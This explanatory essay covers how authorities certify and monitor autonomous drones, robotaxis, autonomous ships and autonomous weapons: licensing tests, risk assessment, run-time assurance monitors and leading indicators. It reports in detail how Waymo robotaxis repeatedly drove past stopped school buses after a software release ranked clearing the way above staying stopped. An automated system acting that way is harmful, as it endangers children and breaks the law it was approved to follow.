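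The two aims can conflict. Suppose people drive 1,000 million miles and have 3 crashes per million miles, or 3,000 in all. Careful and competent drivers would have 2 per million, and so do the automated cars. If automated cars take over 100 million of these miles, there are 100 fewer crashes. But if cheap rides also add another 100 million automated miles, there are 200 more crashes, for a total of 3,100. Every automated car has met the first aim. Whether they have met the second depends on whether "road safety" means the number of crashes, which has risen, or crashes per million miles, which have fallen from 3 to about 2.8.

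The Act requires each authorized vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drove itself, but still has other duties, such as insurance. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false or misleading safety information. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

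Supporters of the careful-and-competent standard can point out that the public understands it and that it doesn't accept a system that is only as good as the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Critics answer that nobody can measure it directly. The law reform bodies whose review led to the Act regarded "how safe is safe enough?" as a political question for ministers, but an assessor still needs a number or a comparison. That choice can go badly wrong, as it did when one of the driver models in UN Regulation 157 crashed where ordinary drivers had not.

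### A driving test for machines

Missy Cummings, the engineer who called for regulation of robotaxis' remote staff after the San Francisco power cut, has proposed adapting human licensing exams to certify autonomous systems. Her 2019 book chapter *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* starts from how authorities license drivers and pilots, which is by checking their knowledge, physical fitness such as eyesight, and practical skill. Authorities could run an equivalent of each check on a machine, such as testing its cameras in rain and low sun in place of an eye test.

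Cummings ranks tasks from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise, with uncertainty increasing at each step. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, stopping at a red light follows a rule, and getting past a crash scene where a police officer's gestures contradict the traffic light requires something closer to expertise. Computers are most dependable at skills, so a useful test for a machine would focus on tasks near the expertise end of the ranking, whereas a human driving test can focus on skills such as parking.

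An exam is useful because it tests the machine's behavior directly, without relying on its documentation. An examiner who has never seen the software can still put a cardboard box on the landing pad and see how the machine responds. Whoever designs the exam must then judge what to test, and the examining body is accountable for whether the tests are good.

But an exam is a small sample. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 10 hours on average would have about a 94 percent chance of getting through a 40-minute test without one. Examiners can't assume that a machine has an adult's general competence, so they would need many more questions. They would also have to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train the system on the answers. A new version of the software is arguably a new candidate, because an update can replace the car's visual system overnight, which doesn't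 happen to a human driver.

In a 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues on the Naval Postgraduate School's robotics team propose four levels at which naval personnel could qualify an unmanned vehicle.

| Level | What the vehicle may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Help save lives in close coordination with a commander | Sailor Overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Help save lives far from the commander | Search and rescue |
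| 3. Advanced | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with an emphasis on restraint | Protecting a merchant ship from pirates |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where an enemy is interfering or deceiving, with a person confirming the target and authorizing lethal force | Protecting ships in port |

The team compares the process to the Navy's "qualification cards", on which sailors collect signatures as they show they can do each task. A vehicle would demonstrate its tasks in a virtual environment with its real hardware and software connected, and reviewers would study its logs after missions. A signature makes a named person responsible for the judgment, which is an advantage over a committee's standard.

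The levels rank missions by how hard it is for a person to step in and how much harm a mistake could do, not by the abilities a vehicle needs. A boat that qualified at Level 3 against pirates might still be poor at spotting a head among waves, which is a Level 1 task. The summary of the levels gives no error rates. Level 4 depends on the person who confirms the target, so the Navy would really be qualifying the vehicle and that person together. If a tired officer on another ship took over the confirmation, the vehicle's card wouldn't show the change. The levels came from four scenarios, and the study team recommended developing a qualification process from them, so there is no trial to show how well it works.

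### Reactions, rules and principles

An authority could also treat different parts of the same machine differently. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer uses broad priorities to deal with situations the rules don't settle.

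| Layer | What the blood drone does | Suitable evidence | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Stays level in a gust | Flight tests and control theory | The manufacturer's control engineers |
| Rules | Stays out of closed airspace | Formal proof and tests of every branch | Whoever translated the rules into software |
| Principles | Gives up the blood if landing would endanger someone | Scenario reviews by experienced operators and independent assessors | Whoever set the priorities |

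The layered scheme lets engineers use methods they already have. They can show that an autopilot is stable without proving anything about ethics, and they can check the airspace rules by computer without modeling the wind. Fisher and colleagues apply the scheme to case studies in seven domains to show that it works beyond aircraft. A regulator can also use it to decide where to assign its most experienced people, because most of the remaining discretion is in the principles layer.

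The scheme also helps a regulator least at that layer. Fisher and colleagues describe a reliable system as one that makes good decisions in all situations, including the rare ones where it has to override a rule, but they leave what makes a decision good to philosophers and psychologists. An authority needs an answer. If the drone can save a patient by landing on a pad with a small chance of hitting a nurse, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and formal proof can only confirm that the software follows that decision.

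Mistakes also pass between layers. The Uber car in Tempe could have had a flawless rule about giving way to pedestrians and still hit Elaine Herzberg, because it never classified her as one. Someone therefore has to certify the connections between layers too, including what the lower layer must detect, and how reliably, for the rule above it to work. Some machines don't have separate layers to certify. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering may follow rules without containing any part an assessor could identify as the rules layer.

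Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's level of autonomy, meaning how little it needs people, from its scope, meaning how much it can do. A vacuum cleaner that only avoids furniture may need no supervision, while one that also plans around the household's schedule may need some. A developer who can't get the principles layer approved can narrow the scope until the rules cover nearly everything, for instance by restricting an aircraft to flights between two fenced pads, or keep the scope and reduce autonomy by passing the hard cases to a person.

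### Approving the company and its staff

If people handle the hard cases, a certificate for the machine alone doesn't cover those people. Part 108 would address this by making the operating company, rather than a certified pilot, responsible. The company's operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all its drones, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights. The FAA would look more closely at companies with bigger fleets or heavier drones.

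A coordinator would have much less control than a pilot. According to an August guide from DroneXL (2025), the rule would exclude joysticks and other manual controls and let coordinators give only simple commands, such as a change of height or heading. The manufacturer's instructions would also determine how many drones one person could supervise and whether a flight needed a coordinator. The manufacturer would therefore make much of the judgment, even though the operating company would answer for the flight.

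Many objections concern training. A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the type of drone. The Transportation Trades Department, a group of 39 American transport unions, calls this too low in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025) and compares it with the 25-hour minimum for other commercial flying. Pilot Institute, quoted in an October article by DroneXL (2025), compares coordinators with airline dispatchers, who need 200 hours of approved training and a certificate. The ten aviation groups asked for a standard licence or at least a standard syllabus. Drones might affect the union members' jobs, and Pilot Institute sells training, but the comparison with dispatchers is reasonable.

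More hours might not solve the problem, though. Suppose a drone has an emergency once in every 1,000 flight hours. A trainee has about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing one in 5 hours and about a 2.5 percent chance in 25 hours. But a company with 100 drones that each fly 6 hours a day would face one every day or two. Practicing emergencies in a simulator matters more, and a rule that only counts hours doesn't ensure that trainees do it.

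Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supports the proposal and notes that these flights already take place under waivers, so the rule would mainly make them open and routine. But the flights under waivers often had more human help than the rule would allow. Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA that most of them combine automation with human control, and DLA Piper reports that other commenters objected that removing direct control would remove a safety backstop. If Aloft is right, pilots are partly responsible for the good record, which makes it weaker evidence for flights on which nobody can take the controls. The FAA should ask how often someone intervened under the waivers and what would have happened otherwise.

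Britain's Act also covers companies. When a car travels with nobody aboard who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The developer is responsible for the driving and the operator for the oversight. In theory this closes the gap in responsibility that affected ambulance crews during the San Francisco power cut, but that depends on what the licence requires when many cars need help at once.

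### Europe's risk assessment and its assumptions

European drone operators often get approval through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS (2024), a group of national aviation authorities, wrote the current version, 2.5. It places each operation at one of six assurance levels (I to VI) and recommends safety objectives for each level. The objectives cover the drone, the company and its crew, so the approval applies to a particular operation. EASA (2023) lists the parties involved as the applicant (who becomes the operator once approved), the manufacturer, the authority, and a competent third party that may assess the evidence.

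SORA is a stepwise decision model, and an assessor can read it like any other mission model. The operator first uses the drone's size and speed and the population below to score the risk to people on the ground. Safety measures lower that score. The operator then combines it with the risk of meeting other aircraft to find the assurance level. Each level allows one-tenth as many losses of control as the level before. The table applies these steps to a blood-delivery drone 2 meters across in airspace with few other aircraft.

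| Step | Ordinary day | Market day |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Starting ground risk | 6 | 7 |
| Credit for a parachute | −1 | −1 |
| Credit for people being indoors | −1 | None |
| Final ground risk | 4 | 6 |
| Assurance level | III | V |
| Losses of control allowed | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

The drone and its crew are the same on both days, but they must be 100 times as reliable on market day. To support these rates with 95 percent confidence from flight hours alone, the company would need about 3,000 hours without a loss of control for an ordinary day and 300,000 for market day. In practice, it would probably avoid the market. But to do that it has to know when the market is on, which a population map based on where people sleep won't show. The assumption that most people below are indoors depends on the time and the weather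 as well as the town.

EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA's assumptions as credible and conservative. That is plausible for the method as a whole, and SORA addresses one complaint about Part 108 by giving credit for parachutes and controlled ground. But somebody has to judge whether each credit is deserved. Two national authorities could reach different conclusions, and small companies may struggle to assemble the evidence.

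Old assumptions also stay in use after a method is updated. Civil Aviation Authority Norway gives approvals that last two years, and it accepted applications under the version before SORA 2.5 until the end of March 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Some operators there could therefore be flying under the older version until 2028.

### A master who may be ashore

Under the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) voluntary code for autonomous ships, the person in charge is still the master, who may work ashore. An IMO working group had earlier agreed that several masters could take turns during one voyage under certain conditions, but only one could be responsible at any moment.

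Keeping the role of master avoids having to reassign the hundreds of duties that maritime law gives it, from helping people in distress to deciding when to leave port. A seaman is also still there to apply open rules such as "the ordinary practice of seamen", and insurers, coastguards and courts know whom to call.

A person can be responsible for a ship without being able to do much about it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for an automated system much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A ship doing 15 knots covers 2.3 kilometers in five minutes. If a master ashore needs those five minutes to understand an alarm, the software will have made the important decisions by then. The master's power to override the software is useful only if the alarm comes early enough and the connection holds. An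 authority approving such a ship should test both conditions with the master who will be on duty, including when another ship in the fleet needs attention.

### Weapons and judgment in advance

Military policymakers face the same choice with far more at stake. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and all need realistic testing. The weapon must also keep to the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask a person, a fallback similar to a civilian drone's.

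The wording doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The United States told a UN meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment over the use of force differs from manual control of the weapon. A commander can supply the judgment in advance by choosing the kind of target, the area and the period, and then launch a weapon that finds the target itself. Navies have done something similar with mines for more than a century.

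Judgment given in advance goes out of date. Suppose a commander checks a patch of sea, sees no civilian vessels and authorizes attacks on anything that emits a certain radar signal. If civilian vessels enter the area at random, once every four hours on average, the chance that at least one has arrived is about 12 percent after half an hour and 78 percent after six hours. Most would not emit the signal, but in the Naval Postgraduate School's scenario an enemy had arranged for the hospital ship to emit it. A short authorization therefore reflects the commander's judgment better than a long one with the same wording.

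Supporters of the American approach argue that it suits very different weapons. They say a ship facing twenty incoming missiles has no time for twenty approvals, and the commander who switched on the defenses has already made the important decision. They also note that commanders remain answerable under the law of war. Critics, including Human Rights Watch, say that "appropriate" lets a military decide for itself how little judgment is enough, and want a treaty that requires meaningful human control. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. These limits would amount to an operating domain for judgment exercised in advance. An inspector could check some of them, but would find it difficult to check whether judgment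 was "appropriate".

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of talks. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, each country decides for itself who must make which judgments and when.

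### Matching the certificate to the people involved

An authority can check its choice by sorting the assumption register by owner. Suppose the blood drone's register has 40 entries. The manufacturer owns 22, the delivery company 13 and the hospitals 3, and 2 have no owner. Certifying the drone alone covers the manufacturer's 22 entries, and certifying the company as well covers 35. The authority could also require a contract that commits the hospitals to their 3, such as keeping the pad clear of parked ambulances. The last 2 depend on the farmer, whom nobody can bind by contract, so the designers have to rely on him less, perhaps by printing a warning and a phone number on the drone and choosing emergency landing sites away from people.

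For a machine that still needs human help, the certificate should normally cover the company and its staff, because they supply part of the judgment. Evidence about the machine is still necessary, since a well-trained coordinator with two buttons can't compensate for a camera that misses people. Fixed requirements remain the cheapest way to deal with batteries, brakes and parachutes. Licensing tests are most useful as a check on an assurance case, because they can catch a failure that the developer wrongly dismissed. The three layers help an authority decide which kind of evidence to ask for, but they are hard to use as the sole basis for a certificate until someone sets a standard for the principles layer.

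| Approach | What it certifies | What it assumes | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirements | A type of machine | The committee foresaw the situations that matter. | Use in conditions that the tests left out, or a duty for someone who can't carry it out |
| Assurance case | An argument about one system and its use | The developer looked hard for flaws, and the assessor could recognize a weak argument. | A false assumption, or a design change that nobody traced through the argument |
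| Licensing test | Performance on a sample of tasks | The machine does as well on tasks that nobody set. | Leaked questions, new software, or a different person in the team |
| Three layers | Control, rule-following and priorities, each with its own evidence | Assessors can separate the layers and agree on the priorities. | Wrong information passed to a correct rule, or a conflict that the priorities don't settle |
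| Company and staff | An operation, including the machine and the people who support it | Trained people are available, understand the situation and can change the outcome. | Staff cuts, a larger fleet, or an event that makes every machine ask for help at once |

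## Watching assumptions after approval

An approval can go out of date even if the machine and its paperwork stay the same. Suppose the certificate for the drone that carries blood between two hospitals assumes that few people live under its route. If a builder then puts up flats there, the entry in the assumption register becomes false, and somebody has to notice and know what to do next.

### Readings, records and reviews

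The best way to watch an assumption depends on how quickly it can fail and whether one observation would reveal the failure.

| How to watch it | Examples | What reveals a failure | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously, by machine | Visibility, delay on the radio link, a flight permission that hasn't expired | One reading | The drone slows down, diverts or lands. |
| In accumulated records | How often dispatchers intervene, how many answers arrive late | A trend over weeks | A manager restricts flights and looks for the cause. |
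| In periodic reviews | Whether training covers current problems, how local helicopter crews use the airspace | A person who asks or goes to look | The company retrains its staff or changes the operation. |

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), propose that a robot carry a description of its own parts and a list of the assumptions in its safety case. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10, the robot can treat it as faulty, use other sensors and tell the operator. A sensor that has lost its calibration is often harder to detect, because its wrong readings arrive on time. Fisher and colleagues expect the robot to detect that it has left the conditions of its certificate or is about to, but not to re-certify itself.

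A person can also make the decision after an automatic warning. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) presents a prototype in which a language model advises the operator of a group of rescue drones. In one example, the wind reaches 22 mph with a worsening forecast, and the model advises flying lower and slower. This design adds the assumption that the operator will read the advice in time.

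Customs change too slowly to trigger an alarm. For example, pedestrians may learn that robotaxis always stop for them and begin to step out more boldly. The logs would record more hard braking but not the reason for it, so somebody has to observe the street from time to time. A review date in each register entry makes these observations more likely to happen.

### Run-time assurance

A machine that detects a failing assumption also needs something safe to do. The usual arrangement is called *run-time assurance*. *GURU* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It works in four steps:

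1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, flies the drone, although nobody has proved it safe.
2. A monitor that is simple enough to verify compares measurements with a limit.
3. If a measurement crosses the limit, a switch gives control to a simpler, trusted controller.
4. The trusted controller does something modest, such as braking and hovering.

In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the complex system once it has recovered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds a milder step: a "shield" changes a single unsafe command and leaves the complex controller in charge. The full switch happens if the change isn't enough or if the assumptions behind the complex controller no longer hold.

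The main guidance for aircraft is ASTM F3269-21 (2021), a standard on keeping aircraft systems with complex functions within safe limits, which the standards body's website lists as active. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. Developers can therefore use functions, including off-the-shelf ones, that ASTM describes as not developed to traditional aerospace standards. According to AI Standards Hub, the monitor, switch and trusted controller must still meet whatever level of rigor the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, explain the thinking behind the revision. The draft they discuss was for unmanned aircraft, but the published title covers aircraft systems in general.

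The switching rule needs a threshold, and the threshold has assumptions of its own. Suppose the blood drone must not cross an airport boundary. It flies towards the boundary at 15 meters per second, the switch takes 0.5 seconds, and the trusted controller brakes at 3 meters per second squared. The drone needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 meters

to stop, so the engineers set the switch to operate 45 meters from the boundary. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2 meters per second squared, the drone needs almost 64 meters and crosses the boundary by 19, even though the monitor and switch worked exactly as specified. A threshold of 70 meters would prevent this, but it would also interrupt many flights in which the network was about to turn away by itself.

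The trusted controller also needs checking. Hovering is a poor fallback for a drone with two minutes of battery left. If the monitor gets its position from the same satellite receiver as the network, one bad signal can give both the wrong position.

A switch that protects one machine may not protect its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime assurance systems guard against immediate dangers such as collisions but don't check whether the vehicle can still finish its mission. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) criticizes the ASTM standard because it provides no way to tell the rest of a swarm why one drone switched. The other drones need this information when the cause, such as ice, could affect them too.

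### A monitor with false alarms and misses

Suppose the blood drone's certificate requires visibility of at least 1 kilometer. The drone makes 10,000 flights a year, and on 100 of them fog cuts visibility below that limit. A camera estimates visibility, and the engineers can choose among three alarm settings.

| Setting | Foggy flights caught | Foggy flights missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
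|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41 percent |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15 percent |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 1,485 | 6 percent |

Fog is rare, so most alarms are false even at the medium setting, as they are for the submarine's sonar in a probably empty area. Moving from medium to strict catches 9 more foggy flights and causes 990 more false alarms, or 110 for each extra foggy flight caught. That may be worthwhile if the drone flies near helicopters, but less so if each diversion delays blood for a patient. That choice belongs in the register with an owner. If the alarms go to a dispatcher, the strict setting may also work less well than the table shows, since people tend to stop reacting to an alarm that is wrong 94 percent of the time.

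A reviewer should ask whether an error rate applies to each flight or each check, because a low rate per check can add up over a flight. A monitor that checks every second makes 1,200 checks in a 20-minute flight, so a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 checks gives about an 11 percent chance of a false alarm on each flight.

These rates also come from tests, and the monitor may do worse in untested conditions. A neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty is easy to add as a monitor, but *GURU* cites evidence that such estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

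### Leading indicators

A company that counts accidents learns about a false assumption after somebody gets hurt. In a 2015 paper, Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who co-wrote the STPA Handbook, proposed using *assumption-based leading indicators* instead. These are warning signs that a particular assumption has failed, is weakening or is about to change. She derives them from the assumptions behind one system's safety instead of using a general list for a whole industry.

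Her published specification of TCAS, the collision-alert system for airliners, assumes that for 20 years traffic will get no denser than 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. This is a good assumption to monitor. An aviation authority could count aircraft around the busiest airports every year and begin a review when the count reached 20.

For a less obvious case, take the shuttle company's assumption that 99 percent of answers arrive within 30 seconds, even with 20 shuttles asking in the same minute. A safety manager could derive an indicator like this:

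1. Ask what would change first if the statement were becoming false. The busiest minute would get busier, and the slowest answers would get slower.
2. Choose measurements, such as the most shuttles asking in any one minute and the time within which 99 percent of answers arrive.
3. Set a level that leaves time to act, such as 15 shuttles or 25 seconds.
4. Name the person who checks the figures every week and decide what that person does when they reach the level.

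The manager could count late answers instead, but that gives less warning. If exactly 1 percent of answers are late, a month with 1,000 answers will have about 10 late ones. Chance would produce 12 or more in nearly one month out of three, so 12 is weak evidence that the assumption has failed. Chance would produce 18 or more in only about one month out of 70, so 18 is good evidence, but by then 18 shuttles have stood in the road for too long.

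Leveson also recommends actions to take before any warning. *Shaping actions*, such as limiting the number of shuttles per operator, help keep an assumption true. *Hedging actions*, such as giving the shuttle a lay-by it can reach without help, prepare for the assumption's failure. *Signposts* are foreseeable events that should prompt a review, such as the fleet's growth to 50 vehicles. She bases this approach on the study of accidents, not on a comparison of companies with and without such indicators. In practice, a long register could produce hundreds of indicators, so a company has to choose among them, and people tend to leave out whatever they consider unlikely.

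### Waymo and the school buses

In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke a Texas law that requires drivers to stop and remain stopped when they approach a stopped school bus showing its stop signals. The rule looks easy for a machine to follow, because the bus has flashing red lights and an arm that swings out.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars had a second rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The two rules had coexisted until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way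 while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Three separate groups found evidence of the problem. On September 22, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet, Waymo's own monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph for a bus and then continuing. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a stopped bus and past children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report about the Atlanta incident. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and calls the likelihood of similar earlier incidents high.

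The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant police chief for the district said that bus drivers had reported nothing. By November 20 the district had found 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

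Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analyzing an increase in such events. A company committee decided on October 30 to send out a fix, and all the affected cars had it by November 17. With the fix, the cars would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo decided on December 2 to formally recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 citations related to the behavior and no collisions.

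In its letter, the district complained that five violations had followed Waymo's November 5 message about software updates. Some cars didn't receive the fix until November 17, so those violations are weaker evidence against it than they seem. But violations continued after that date. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Changing how the car ranks its goals couldn't have prevented one of these, the January 12 incident, because a remote agent had wrongly told the stopped car that the bus's signals weren't active.

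On November 6, 2026, the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is a step in an investigation and does not establish that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. The NTSB also had its own inquiry open.

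The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it. Suppose there were 20 violations in the 9 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Three-fifths would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have dropped from 2.2 to 0.9. An investigator also needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA requested that number for each vehicle (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's public figure is vaguer. Its safety chief told a television station that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026).

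The school-bus rule was sound. Its weak points were its rank among the car's other rules and its reliance on someone or something to determine correctly whether the signals were active. Both could go in an assumption register. A useful leading indicator for the first would be how often the software classifies the car as being in the way of a school bus with its red lights flashing. That number should be zero, and it would probably have risen as soon as cars began driving with the new release, even among cars that didn't move. It takes hindsight to pick this indicator out of thousands, but the law already gives a reason to count how often a car moves before the stop arm folds, because it forbids doing so.

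### What should reopen a certificate

An authority can decide in advance which changes call for new evidence.

| Change | What it could make false | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Any behavior that passed its tests in the old version | The full set of tests, run again on the new version |
| A new place | Assumptions about local laws, weather and driving customs | Local trials, and interviews with police, bus drivers and dispatchers |
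| Fewer or differently trained staff | "Someone answers promptly and correctly" | An unannounced drill with the planned staff |
| A larger fleet with the same staff | The same assumption, as in the 2025 San Francisco power cut | A drill with the planned number of vehicles |

An update that only changes the color of a button in the passenger app shouldn't need a review. The developer's search of the register already lists the entries that a change affects, and the authority could review the change before its release if any of those entries has a severe consequence. But the August release shows that this list could be incomplete, because an engineer who changed how the car predicts other vehicles' behavior might well not have included "stays stopped for school buses". The developer should therefore repeat all the safety tests after such a change, including those that seem unrelated.

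The authority should also reopen a certificate when an assumption fails, even if nobody has changed the machine. It could then suspend only the part of the approval that depends on that assumption, such as flights over the new flats, while the company looks for another route.

### Does re-approval delay safety fixes?

Developers object that frequent re-approval would keep cars with known faults on the road. Waymo finished updating its cars 18 days after its decision. If an authority had taken another eight weeks to approve the fix, Austin could have had about 12 more violations at the earlier rate. Companies might also save up small fixes to avoid repeated reviews, or become reluctant to look for faults.

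This is a serious objection, but the school-bus case also supports the other side. American law doesn't require federal approval before a company changes its driving software, so Waymo released the fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall. The release that caused the problem hadn't needed approval either.

One proposed answer is to approve a type of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. UN Regulation 156 takes a related approach for cars. Authorities audit the manufacturer's process for managing updates and re-examine any update that affects an approved feature. Both approaches work best for changes that someone foresaw.

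An authority could also allow an urgent fix immediately and review it afterwards, if the fix is narrow and reversible. Or it could restrict the machine while it examines the fix. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had stopped. The district was still asking for the pause in January. The drawback of such a pause is that some passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and five human drivers passed the bus on January 12. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But a pause limited to school hours, or to streets with bus stops, would shift far fewer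 passengers to human drivers than a general one.

Companies can also release new software to a few vehicles first. This limits the harm, but a small trial may not reveal a rare fault. Austin and Atlanta together recorded about two violations a week, from a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars would run for 15 weeks on average before its first recorded violation. The trial would need a measurement that could show the fault sooner, such as how often the software classifies a stopped car as being in the bus's way.
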